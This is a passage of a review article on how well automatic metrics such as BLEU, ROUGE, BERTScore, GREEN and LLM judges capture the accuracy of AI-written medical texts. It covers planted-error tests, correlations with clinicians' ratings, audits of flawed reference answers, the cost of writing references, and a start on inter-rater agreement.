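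GREEN's low result is surprising because it did well on shorter texts. Yang and colleagues tested metrics on 599 radiology texts, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. GREEN scored the correct rewrite higher 98.0% of the time, compared with 62.4% for RaTEScore, 48.9% for BLEU-4 and 47.2% for ROUGE-L. Yet in the test with full reports, GREEN scored the harmless rewording above the version with one missing abnormality in only 54% of cases. One error may be harder to detect among many findings. GREEN's developers also built it on chest X-ray reports, while the full-report test included other scans.

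### Sides, negations, spinal levels and doses

*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert one, two or many errors into chest CT reports, mainly wrong sides and wrong negations, and measured how far each score fell below that of the unaltered report. With one error, GREEN fell by 0.08 and RadGraph F1 by 0.09. With many errors, GREEN fell by 0.61, RadGraph F1 by 0.40 and BERTScore by only 0.02. If this was a raw BERTScore from RoBERTa-large, which gives unrelated sentences about 0.83, the drop is about 12% of the usable range, which is still small for a report with many errors.

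They also rephrased reports from seven models while trying to preserve the content. RadGraph F1 changed by between -42% and +69%, depending on the model. The metric is sensitive to errors, but a change in its score may come entirely from style. GREEN was one of the two most stable metrics.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to alter lumbar spine MRI reports. They scaled BERTScore so that random words scored 0 and an exact copy scored 100. Reversing negations lowered the score by 6.6%, and so did replacing words with synonyms. Naming the wrong part of the spine lowered it by only 5.3%, although a surgeon who relied on such a report could operate on the wrong disc. Superficial changes to the structure, such as added stock phrases, lowered it by 11.5%.

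*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) plants errors in clinic notes. One type of error removes every mention of a detail, such as a dose or the affected side of the body. According to the paper, ROUGE should react weakly to this because nearly all the words remain. Another type adds an invented normal finding, such as "cranial nerves II–XII intact", which might even raise a concept-overlap score like MEDCON.

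Tests on general text had similar results. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), GPT-4o altered facts in every sentence of the reference summaries, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore hardly fell. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) lengthened summaries without changing their content. The correlation between lengthening and score should have been near 0, but it was -1.0 for BERTScore and all the word-overlap metrics. BLEU-4 was also unstable in Zhou and colleagues' test of paraphrased medical answers, where its variation relative to the mean was 0.910, compared with 0.014 for FAITH.

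### Planted errors and real errors

Researchers choose how many words a planted error changes, and this largely determines how far a similarity metric's score falls. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* replaced as few words as possible, because new content would have penalised ROUGE and BERTScore unfairly. Such small edits make a small drop in score almost inevitable, whereas a real error may come with quite different wording.

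The edits also don't always match their labels. Palau and colleagues' category of exchanged medical terms includes both "disc bulge" for "disc herniation", which are different findings, and "vertebral slippage" for "spondylolisthesis", which mean the same thing. One of the stock phrases they treat as empty is a medical claim that there are no additional significant abnormalities. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently validated their edits. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used an entailment model to check that its rewrites preserved the facts, but notes that properly checking negated summaries would require people to compare each statement with a long source.

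Even a correctly inserted error may be less clinically significant than intended. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write three versions of each of 100 CT reports, with up to seven errors per version that were meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read each version without knowing which errors it contained. Over 600 readings, they logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant. ReEvalMed's clinicians reviewed pairs that a model had written to be either harmful or harmless, and they might have sorted some differently if they had read them blind.

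Corbière and colleagues' metric, RadMatch, lists the findings in both reports, matches them, and grades differences in ten attributes such as side, size and certainty. It then counts the significant errors. On these CT reports, its count had a Kendall correlation of 0.45 with the radiologists' counts, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON. The two radiologists' counts had a correlation of only 0.40 with each other, so a metric could match human agreement without a high correlation.

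Real models also make errors that these tests hardly cover. Corbière and colleagues examined models that write CT reports. One of them, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) in 57% of the scans whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of the scans whose reference did not. Another model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose reference described a prostate. These models seem to repeat common findings regardless of the scan, whereas the tests make changes such as swapping "left" and "right" in an otherwise correct report.

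A metric can therefore do well on planted errors and still fail in use. Corbière and colleagues also tested metrics on 624 chest X-ray reports written by three models, with no planted errors. RadMatch's correlation with radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.52, and the best earlier metric's was less than half that.

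## Correlation studies of similarity scores and clinicians' ratings

Correlation studies compare metric scores with clinicians' ratings on answers as models wrote them, without errors planted by researchers. For BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, the correlations range from about 0 to almost 0.6, and most are below 0.4.

### Answers about rare lymphatic diseases

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used 25 questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases in which the lymphatic system develops abnormally. A specialist chose the questions from earlier research with patients and from a patient group's website. Seven models answered every question, giving 175 answers. Three doctors who specialise in these diseases rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had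 written it. Their ratings agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1.

Because specialists would have needed a long time to write reference answers, Zhao and colleagues used the answers of the best-rated model, GPT-4, which averaged 4.77, as references and tested the metrics on the other six models' 150 answers. The Spearman correlation with the doctors' average rating was 0.24 for METEOR, 0.33 for ROUGE-L, 0.36 for BLEU and 0.41 for BERTScore. When GPT-4 was prompted to grade the answers with the same references, the correlation was 0.76.

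With 150 answers, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.41 is about ±0.13, assuming the answers are independent. The order of the four metrics is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and the GPT-4 judge is too large to be chance. The choice of references might have helped that judge, since it was comparing answers with text from the same model. This can't explain most of its lead, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o still had correlations of about 0.66 to 0.70 when they graded without references.

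The averages for each model show what the scores would tell someone who was choosing between them.

| Model | Doctors' rating | BERTScore | METEOR | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 3.68 |
| Mistral | 3.43 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 3.28 |
| Qwen2 | 3.40 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.95 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.93 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2.64 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 2.52 |

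The BERTScore averages range only from 0.84 to 0.88, which makes single values hard to use. Mistral and Llama 3.2 both average 0.87, but the doctors rated them half a point apart.

Zhao and colleagues write that several metrics scored DeepSeek-R1-8B relatively highly although the doctors rated it lowest. Their averages hardly support this, since the model ranked fifth of six on ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore and fourth on METEOR. Gemma 2 is a clearer mismatch, because it ranked last on all four metrics but fourth with the doctors. Of the 15 pairs of models, the rounded BERTScore averages put ten in the doctors' order, tie three and reverse two, both of which involve Gemma 2. METEOR matches the doctors' order on nine pairs and reverses six, which is little better than chance. The GPT-4 judge reverses only one pair.

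GPT-4o was less good at separating acceptable answers from poor ones. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the ratings into low (1 to 3) and high (4 or 5), its correlation with the doctors fell to about 0.51. It gave high scores to some well-organised answers that made false statements about how a disease works or how people inherit it. Its scores could also change when it graded the same answer again. It graded one answer, about whether one of the four diseases is hereditary, 50 times. The doctors had rated this answer 5, but GPT-4o gave it a 5 in only 52% of the runs and a 1 in 34%.

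### Handoff notes from the emergency department

When a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward, a doctor may write a handoff note for the team taking over. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 to write these notes. They scored the model's notes and doctors' notes for the same patients against a set of references. Three emergency physicians then rated both kinds of note for 50 patients.

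| Measure | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's notes scored far higher than the doctors' notes on the similarity metrics, but the physicians preferred the doctors' notes on every criterion. They also found errors more often in the model's notes (9.6%) than in the doctors' (2.0%).

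The references probably explain much of this. The hospital's original handoff notes varied in quality, so an informatics specialist and three emergency physicians spent 200 hours improving them. The model trained on about 1,500 of the improved notes and learned their style, whereas the doctors had written their notes before that style existed. The three physicians who helped improve the references also rated the notes, and they preferred the ones that looked less like their own references.

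Hartman and colleagues got the same result with SCALE, which needs no reference and measures how well the patient's source notes entail a text. The model's text scored 0.691 and the doctors' scored 0.456. They point out that doctors write concisely, use jargon, and add things they know that are not in the source notes. An entailment score penalises these additions even when they are true.

The study compares only two groups of notes, so it cannot show whether ROUGE could rank the model's own notes from best to worst. It does show how misleading a similarity metric can be when one of the two writers has trained on the references.

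### Summaries, recommendations and diagnoses

A tumour board is a meeting where cancer specialists discuss individual patients' care. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) had models summarise cases for these meetings and predict the board's recommendations. The cases came from several hospitals in the United States and Germany. Oncologists rated the summaries.

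*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study that used the health records of 30 patients. Six open models extracted what a radiologist would want to know before interpreting an abdominal CT scan, such as complaints, past operations and laboratory results. Small groups of experts rated the summaries by consensus on six criteria.

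Two earlier studies found weak correlations between similarity scores and clinicians' ratings. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2024), in *Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization*, asked ten physicians to compare models' summaries with experts'. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, had GPT-3.5 list likely diagnoses from the daily notes on hospital patients.

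| Study | Task | Raters | What they rated | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Answers about rare diseases | 3 specialists | Accuracy | BLEU 0.36, ROUGE-L 0.33, BERTScore 0.41 |
| Yim and colleagues | Tumour-board summaries, four datasets | Oncologists | Overall quality | BLEU 0.04 to 0.24, ROUGE 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Yim and colleagues | Predicted recommendations, three datasets | Doctors and medical annotators | Overall quality | BLEU 0.00 to 0.28, ROUGE 0.20 to 0.27 |
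| Vasilev and colleagues | Summaries for radiologists | 18 experts in small groups | Relevance | BLEU 0.45, ROUGE-L 0.46, BERTScore 0.57 |
| Vasilev and colleagues | The same summaries | The same experts | Hallucinations | BLEU 0.11, ROUGE-L 0.19, BERTScore 0.23 |
| Van Veen and colleagues | Summaries of reports, questions and notes | 10 physicians | Correctness, completeness, conciseness | About 0.2 |
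| Croxford and colleagues | Diagnoses from daily notes | 2 senior physicians, 2 other medical professionals | Diagnostic accuracy | ROUGE-L 0.11 |

Other correlations fall within the same range. Zhou and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.081 for BLEU-4. BERTScore's correlations averaged about 0.20 to 0.41 on the English sets of MORQA, a benchmark with several expert answers to each medical question.

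Medical training data did not help much. Croxford and colleagues tested ten metrics, several of which used models trained on clinical notes or medical abstracts. The best was a variant of BERTScore whose vectors came from a model trained on the UMLS medical vocabularies. Its correlation with clinicians' ratings was 0.185, not significantly better than ROUGE-L's. A version of BLEURT adapted to clinical notes had a correlation of -0.18, so it tended to give higher scores to worse lists of diagnoses.

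The pilot study reports the best results for similarity metrics in the table. BERTScore correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings than an LLM judge did, though the judge was a compressed Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, much weaker than the GPT judges in the other studies. It is also unclear which texts the summaries were compared with. Vasilev and colleagues say that four physicians provided reference summaries, but *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same 30 records, says that no ideal summaries were available and that comparison was possible only with the source text. If the second account is right, the correlation of 0.57 is between the experts' ratings and the summaries' similarity to the patient's record.

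### Short answers and wide gaps in quality

Similarity scores can work well when a question has a short answer. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), models answered exam questions in Arabic, such as which nerve carries taste from the back third of the tongue. The answers were usually one to four words long. On 100 of these answers, BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with human labels, twice what most studies of longer texts have found. GPT-5.2 reached 0.98 when it compared each answer with the reference.

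If the reference is "the glossopharyngeal nerve", almost every correct answer will contain that name or a close synonym, while a wrong one will name something else. The answer is a single claim, so it can't be mostly right with one dangerous mistake.

The same paper also tested longer answers, with models writing the doctor's last reply in a set of conversations with patients. The original model had the highest BERTScore, 58.4 out of 100, but GPT-5.2 judged only 44% of its replies correct. Two retrained versions shared the lowest BERTScore, 48.3, but had the most correct replies, at 76% and 75%. The retrained models wrote short replies and often mixed English terms into the Arabic, which probably lowered their scores against the doctors' Arabic references. The reversal is large, but it is weaker evidence than the correlation studies because GPT-5.2 is not a clinician.

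MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), provides more evidence in BERTScore's favour. It scores free-text answers by averaging the grades of three large language models, together called a jury. To test the jury, Bedi and colleagues had clinicians rate 56 outputs: 31 clinic notes from ACI-Bench and 25 answers to health questions from MEDIQA-QA. The table gives intraclass correlations with the clinicians' ratings, after rescaling so that only relative scores count.

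| Outputs | Jury | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Clinic notes | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Health questions | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

Bedi and colleagues have too little data to show, as they conclude, that the jury matches clinicians' judgment better than the standard metrics do. The 95% confidence interval is 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury and 0.05 to 0.67 for BERTScore, and on each of the two datasets one of the similarity metrics beat the jury.

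The formula also partly explains why these figures look higher than the correlations in other studies. For two sets of rescaled scores with a Pearson correlation r, this type of intraclass correlation is 2r / (1 + r), so a value of 0.44 corresponds to an r of about 0.28, and 0.47 to about 0.31. BERTScore's result is therefore typical for medical text. Surprisingly, the jury did hardly any better.

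A metric's correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In the earlier example, five invented answers had ratings from 1 to 5, and the metric's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with those ratings. Keeping only the middle three answers lowers the correlation to 0.50, although no score has changed. The metric ranked the best and worst answers correctly but reversed two of the middle ones.

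Something similar happened at one hospital in the tumour-board study, where 91% of the overall ratings were 4 or 5. On those summaries, every metric that Yim and colleagues tested, including the LLM judges, had a correlation below 0.1. Thirteen oncologists with different preferences shared the work, so much of the difference between a 4 and a 5 may have depended on who was rating. In the pilot study, by contrast, the models' average ratings for relevance ranged from 2.4 to 3.8, and ratings varied widely among each model's summaries too. The task also required a fixed list of facts, which leaves less room for different wordings than an open question does.

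Similarity metrics may become less useful as models improve. They can often detect answers that are off topic or leave out most of the expected content, but better models make fewer of these mistakes.

### Comparing claims with the reference

Some newer metrics keep the reference answer but compare claims instead of words. *DocLens*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to split the reference and the output into claims. Claim recall is the share of the reference's claims that the output entails, and claim precision is the share of the output's claims that the reference entails. Xie and colleagues report that these scores agreed with medical experts' judgments much better than existing metrics did.

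The warfarin examples show why. "Avoid ibuprofen if you use warfarin" entails the reference's only claim, so its recall and precision should both be 1, but its BLEU score was 0. "Do take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin" contradicts that claim, so both should be 0, but its BLEU score was 0.77. True and false additions can still lower precision equally, though. The reference does not mention bleeding, so the first sentence's precision would halve if it added either the true claim that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding or the false claim that it can prevent such bleeding.

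TBFact, which Yim and colleagues designed for tumour boards, works in a similar way but defines in advance what counts as a fact. Each fact has a main item, such as a treatment or a test, and may have attributes, such as a date or a part of the body. A fact gets a full point if the other text entails all of it. It gets half a point if the other text entails the main item but not every attribute, so radiotherapy recorded for the wrong hip could still earn half a point.

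The table compares TBFact with ROUGE and a GPT judge by their Spearman correlations with the overall human rating. The GPT judge also rated completeness, accuracy and relevance.

| Dataset | ROUGE | TBFact recall | TBFact precision | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, US online tumour board | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Summaries, US regional hospital | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Summaries, Stanford | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
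| Summaries, Essen | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Recommendations, US regional hospital | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Recommendations, Essen | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Recommendations, University of Washington | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

TBFact recall correlated more strongly with clinicians' ratings than ROUGE did on five of the seven datasets, and the gain was largest for recommendations. A recommendation is often a single sentence naming a test or treatment, so it is fairly clear whether a model has predicted it correctly. The GPT judge did better than TBFact recall on six of the seven datasets, but it gives only a single number, while TBFact shows which facts are missing.

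TBFact precision was close to useless for summaries from the online tumour board because the models' summaries were usually longer than the references, and the metric counted every additional fact as an error, even if it was true.

Yim and colleagues tried checking the output's facts against the patient's whole history instead of the reference, but this weakened the correlation with human ratings. On the Essen data, the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients fell from 0.287 to 0.142 for summaries and from 0.226 to 0.015 for recommendations. A long medical history supports almost anything a model copies from it, including facts that don't matter to the decision. The history alone doesn't show which facts an expert would consider important, as a good reference does. One model's recommendations scored 0.609 against the patients' histories but only 0.166 against the board's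 real recommendations.

### One rating for a whole answer

Nearly all these studies correlate one score per text with one rating per text, which gives little evidence of whether a metric can find a particular false claim. In the pilot study, BERTScore's correlation was 0.57 with relevance but only 0.23 with hallucinations. Part of the difference may come from the rating scale, because the experts recorded only whether a summary contained a hallucination. But the LLM judges also missed hallucinations. Among one model's 30 summaries, the experts found nine with hallucinations, and each of the two judges identified only two. In another case, the judge missed that a summary reported a high fever of 39.0 °C when the record gave a normal temperature of 36.6 °C.

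The tumour-board study also shows that overall ratings depend on more than factual accuracy. Oncologists checked some of the summaries fact by fact, and Yim and colleagues calculated the share of correct facts in each. In two datasets, this share had Spearman correlations of 0.50 and 0.75 with the rating for factual accuracy, but only 0.35 and 0.56 with the overall rating. A program that checked facts as well as these oncologists did would therefore still correlate only modestly with overall ratings. A metric's correlation with overall ratings, whether low or high, doesn't prove how well it detects errors.

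Raters can also miss errors or leave them out of the rating. In one case that Yim and colleagues print in full, the reference written by an oncologist describes a lung cancer found by a biopsy of the right upper lobe, but the model's summary puts the cancer in the left upper lobe. At least one of the texts seems to have the wrong lung, yet the same oncologist gave the summary 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

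## Audits of the reference answers themselves

If the error in the lung cancer case is in the reference, even a perfect similarity metric would give the correct summary a lower score. A better formula can stop a correct paraphrase from scoring 0, but it can't correct a mistake in the reference or remove facts from it that the model couldn't have known. Several teams have therefore audited the references.

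### Facts missing from the model's notes

A doctor writes a discharge summary when a patient leaves hospital. It describes the stay and what should happen next, such as a new dose or a follow-up appointment. Researchers often use these summaries as reference answers because hospitals already have them.

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such a reference a model could have found in its notes. The study used 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Two models, Llama-3.3-70B and the medically trained Med42-v2-70B, summarised each stay from the notes.

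The FairSumEval method uses a third model, GPT-OSS 120B, to split the physician's summary and the model's summary into single facts. GPT-OSS then checks whether the notes support each fact and whether the other summary contains it. These checks separate two kinds of omission that a similarity metric treats alike. A model may leave out a diagnosis that was in the notes, or an appointment that the physician arranged on the last day and recorded only in the discharge summary.

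The physicians' summaries contained 33,522 facts, about 168 per stay, and the notes supported only 6,301 of them (18.8%). A model that reproduced every supported fact would include less than a fifth of the facts in the reference. The models wrote far fewer facts, about 52 and 60 per stay, and the notes supported 65.4% of Llama's facts and 63.5% of Med42's.

FairSumEval calculates one overlap score for supported facts and another for unsupported facts:

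matches = (physician's facts found in the model's summary + model's facts found in the physician's summary) / 2

overlap = matches / (physician's facts + model's facts − matches)

The overlap score averages the matches counted in each direction because one summary may state in a single fact what the other spreads over two. Llama's summaries contained 2,091 of the physicians' 6,301 supported facts, and the physicians' summaries contained 3,240 of Llama's 6,814. The average is 2,665.5 matches among 10,449.5 distinct facts, an overlap of 0.255. The same calculation gives only 0.024 for unsupported facts. Dua and colleagues calculate the scores for each stay and then average them, which gives 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for unsupported facts with Llama, and 0.236 and 0.026 with Med42.

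Llama missed about two thirds of the physicians' facts that were supported by the notes. But more than half of its own supported facts were absent from the physicians' summaries, and a comparison with the reference alone would count those as errors.

The next table shows how ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 correlated with the two overlap scores across the 200 stays (Spearman).

| Model | Metric | Overlap on supported facts | Overlap on unsupported facts |
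|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | BLEU-4 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Med42-v2-70B | ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Med42-v2-70B | BLEU-4 | -0.06 | 0.36 |

Both metrics tracked agreement on unsupported facts more closely than agreement on supported ones, so they are poor measures of how well a model summarises the notes it has. Length may explain part of this. When the model's summary is short, a long reference lowers ROUGE-L and also the overlap on unsupported facts, because most of the extra facts are unsupported. BERTScore showed the same pattern for Llama's summaries but no clear difference for Med42's.

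### Why so many facts lack support

An unsupported fact may still be correct. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used the same database and explains that it has notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but no notes from other hospital units or outpatient clinics. The physicians who wrote the summaries could read the missing notes, and they had also talked to the patient and the care team. Clinicians tend to trust such summaries. In a blinded Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of 292 physicians' summaries and 85.3% of a model's summaries of the same stays.

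The rule for support was also strict, requiring the notes to state every meaningful detail of a fact. About a third of the models' own facts failed this test, even though the models had only the notes to work from. Some of those facts must be hallucinations, but others may be reasonable inferences or mistakes by GPT-OSS.

Clinicians checked only 20 of GPT-OSS's judgements about support and agreed with 19. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 797 and agreed with 88.0%, rejecting about 10% of the "supported" labels and 14% of the "unsupported" ones. If Claude's judgements were all correct and these rates held for the physicians' facts, the supported share would rise from 18.8% to about 28%, and most of the reference would still be unsupported.

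The models' limited context doesn't explain the result either. In 86 of the stays, the notes were too long for the models, so Dua and colleagues kept only the earliest. In the other 114, where the models had all the selected notes, the share of supported facts was even lower, at 14.3%. Laboratory tables and medication orders might have supported more facts, but the study used only notes.

An earlier audit of MIMIC-III, *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), found more support. It covered only the section of the discharge summary that narrates the stay, and checked sentences automatically by matching medical terms and calculating BERTScore precision. By this test, 41% of the sentences had support. One unsupported sentence says the patient coughed frequently and received two kinds of Robitussin, a cough medicine, but the matching notes mention an occasional cough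 and no Robitussin. A metric that compares summaries with this reference would score a summary that hallucinated the drug above one that kept to the notes.

References also leave out information. *What's in a Summary?* (2021) cites a review in which 33% to 63% of discharge summaries lacked diagnostic test results and 2% to 43% lacked follow-up plans. A model scored against one of these summaries would lose points for correctly including a missing result.

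*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this penalty can be. Its benchmark, BRIE, contains 508 questions about hospital patients' histories. A language model wrote the reference answers and clinicians checked them. Depending on the model tested and how it searched the record, only 17% to 63% of the facts in the tested model's answers were in the reference. Yet in a sample of 50 queries, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the patient's record.

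### Doctors' answers scored against their colleagues'

Even when all the references are correct, a good answer can differ from them. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by scoring doctors' answers as if a model had written them.

MORQA contains medical questions in English and Chinese. Some concern skin conditions or wounds and include photographs, while others come from a US health information service or Chinese online consultations. Medical professionals wrote the reference answers, usually two or more per question, and experts gave 16,041 ratings to answers from models and other systems. On the English skin and wound questions, two practising doctors rated each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and they could disagree with the references. For the Chinese questions, a single rater with medical training but no current practice judged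 whether the answers were consistent with the references.

For the held-out test, Yim and colleagues used wound questions that three doctors had answered. They compared one doctor's answer with the other two, and GPT-4o's answer with all three.

| Measure | Doctor, English | GPT-4o, English | Doctor, Chinese | GPT-4o, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
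| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Experts | 0.975 | 0.863 | 0.975 | 0.661 |

Every automatic score was higher for GPT-4o, but the experts clearly preferred the doctors' answers. The English differences in ROUGE-L and BERTScore are tiny, and GPT-4o had an advantage because it was compared with three references instead of two. Even so, a useful metric should have put the doctors well ahead. A low score is also weak evidence of a bad answer, since the doctors' answers had a BLEU score of only 0.047 even though colleagues would almost always accept them.

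The two expert figures are not quite comparable. The doctors' figure, 0.975, is the share of colleagues' answers that a doctor found acceptable. The paper doesn't define GPT-4o's figure, 0.863, but it is probably an average that includes half marks, because 160.5 points from 186 ratings (two raters on 93 test questions) would give that number. If so, the experts fully accepted at most 86.3% of GPT-4o's English answers.

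### References that are wrong

Stinard (2026) found more basic faults in the reference answers of *ClinicalBench*, a benchmark of 400 questions about the records of 43 patients, such as whether a condition is still current or which drugs changed between two admissions. Software produced the reference answers from the hospital notes, and a physician's review of a small sample led to 54 corrections. Stinard, an emergency physician who designed the benchmark, then reviewed 120 questions with two answers each, without knowing which system had written which answer.

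Only 44% of the references were fully correct, and 29.5% were wrong. The software often treated "history of heart failure" as heart failure that had resolved, although doctors usually use the phrase for a chronic condition. One reference listed a patient as having no swelling, although the physical examination found it on both sides. None of the references about medication changes were fully correct, because the software had confused drugs given in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge.

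A keyword-matching program graded the answers against these references and, in Stinard's judgement, wrongly failed 97 of 240. Faulty references accounted for 63% of those failures. Where the reference was correct, the program agreed with the physician 64.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% overall. Better references would therefore have helped, but the program would still have misjudged about a third of the answers. BLEU or BERTScore would have compared the answers with the same faulty references.

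Stinard also built one of the systems under test, which could have biased the audit. However, two outside physicians reviewed 100 of the answers and found a higher share of the references defective, 61% to 64%.

Software wrote these references, so the result doesn't show that clinicians' own answers are as bad. Other benchmarks have done much better. Three doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology checked 100 answers for *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions about patient records. By majority vote, they found 96 correct and one incorrect, with three uncertain.

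Wrong references may also matter less for comparing models than for measuring accuracy. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the keys, rejected 125. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed the models' ranking. Most of the 612 were questions on which leading models disagreed or every model failed, so the error rate for the whole exam is probably lower.

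### More references, and better ones

One obvious remedy is to collect several reference answers for each question, which Cahoon and colleagues tried with 100 BRIE questions. They used a language model to generate other interpretations of each question and matching answers, and physicians found at least one more valid answer for 87 of the questions. Scoring each response against the valid answer it matched best raised fact recall by 0.12 and fact precision by 0.14. Some of this gain is automatic, because the best of several scores can't be lower than the original one. The best and worst systems stayed the same, but one in the middle rose from 10th to 4th on recall.

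Studies disagree on whether extra references improve a metric's correlation with human judgment, and higher scores don't by themselves make a metric more accurate. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) found that higher-quality references improved the correlation for individual segments, and that using up to seven references per segment helped every metric. But *SQuALITY* (2022), a dataset of story summaries with several references each, found almost no benefit from extra references, because a summary tended to get similar scores whichever reference it was compared with. In MORQA, extra references helped GPT-4o as a judge on wound questions but not on skin questions.

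Extra references also can't make up for notes the model wasn't given. If five physicians had all read the outpatient records, all five discharge summaries could include facts missing from the model's input. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* proposes rewriting unsupported sentences to fit the notes, mainly to improve training data. Using this method for evaluation would require checking every statement in the reference against the patient's record. A researcher who can do that reliably could check the model's statements the same way.

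### What references cost

Simple references are fairly cheap. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) paid clinicians $50 for every ten replies to patients' messages and estimated that ten would take an hour. At that rate, three references for each of 1,000 messages would cost $15,000 and take 300 hours.

Specialist material takes more work. For *CardioBench* (2026), 16 cardiologists wrote the questions and answers, and two senior cardiologists reviewed every item. Rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet, are expensive too. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese benchmark graded with rubrics, planned an hour of physicians' time per case and paid about 11,000 yen. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, at a cost of about $29.50, while a language model wrote rubrics for $0.02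 each.

Model-written references would be similarly cheap, but their quality varies so much that someone still has to check a sample before trusting the rest. Clinicians judged 92.0% of BRIE's generated answers consistent with the patient's chart, whereas fewer than half of the ClinicalBench references were fully correct.

Records that researchers can share are scarce, and money doesn't solve that. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes MIMIC-III as the only viable public dataset for its task, despite the amount of unsupported content in the references. BRIE has since added records from Stanford, but for only 68 patients.

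Reference-free methods also need experts, because researchers have to test them against human verdicts. For VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements, with three clinicians per statement. That is about seven minutes of expert time per statement. But once researchers have tested a checker, they can use it on new text. A reference answer is only useful for the question it answers, and nobody can write one before a patient asks the question.

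## How far clinicians agree on whether a statement is true

Researchers test reference-free checkers against clinicians' verdicts, but clinicians often disagree. If two doctors give the same claim different verdicts, a checker cannot agree with both. The apparent size of the disagreement depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters judge the same way. When errors are rare, it can be high even for a useless checker. Suppose clinicians judge 1,000 claims and find 50 false. A checker that approves everything agrees with the clinicians on 950 claims, or 95%, and finds no errors.

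Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

kappa = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

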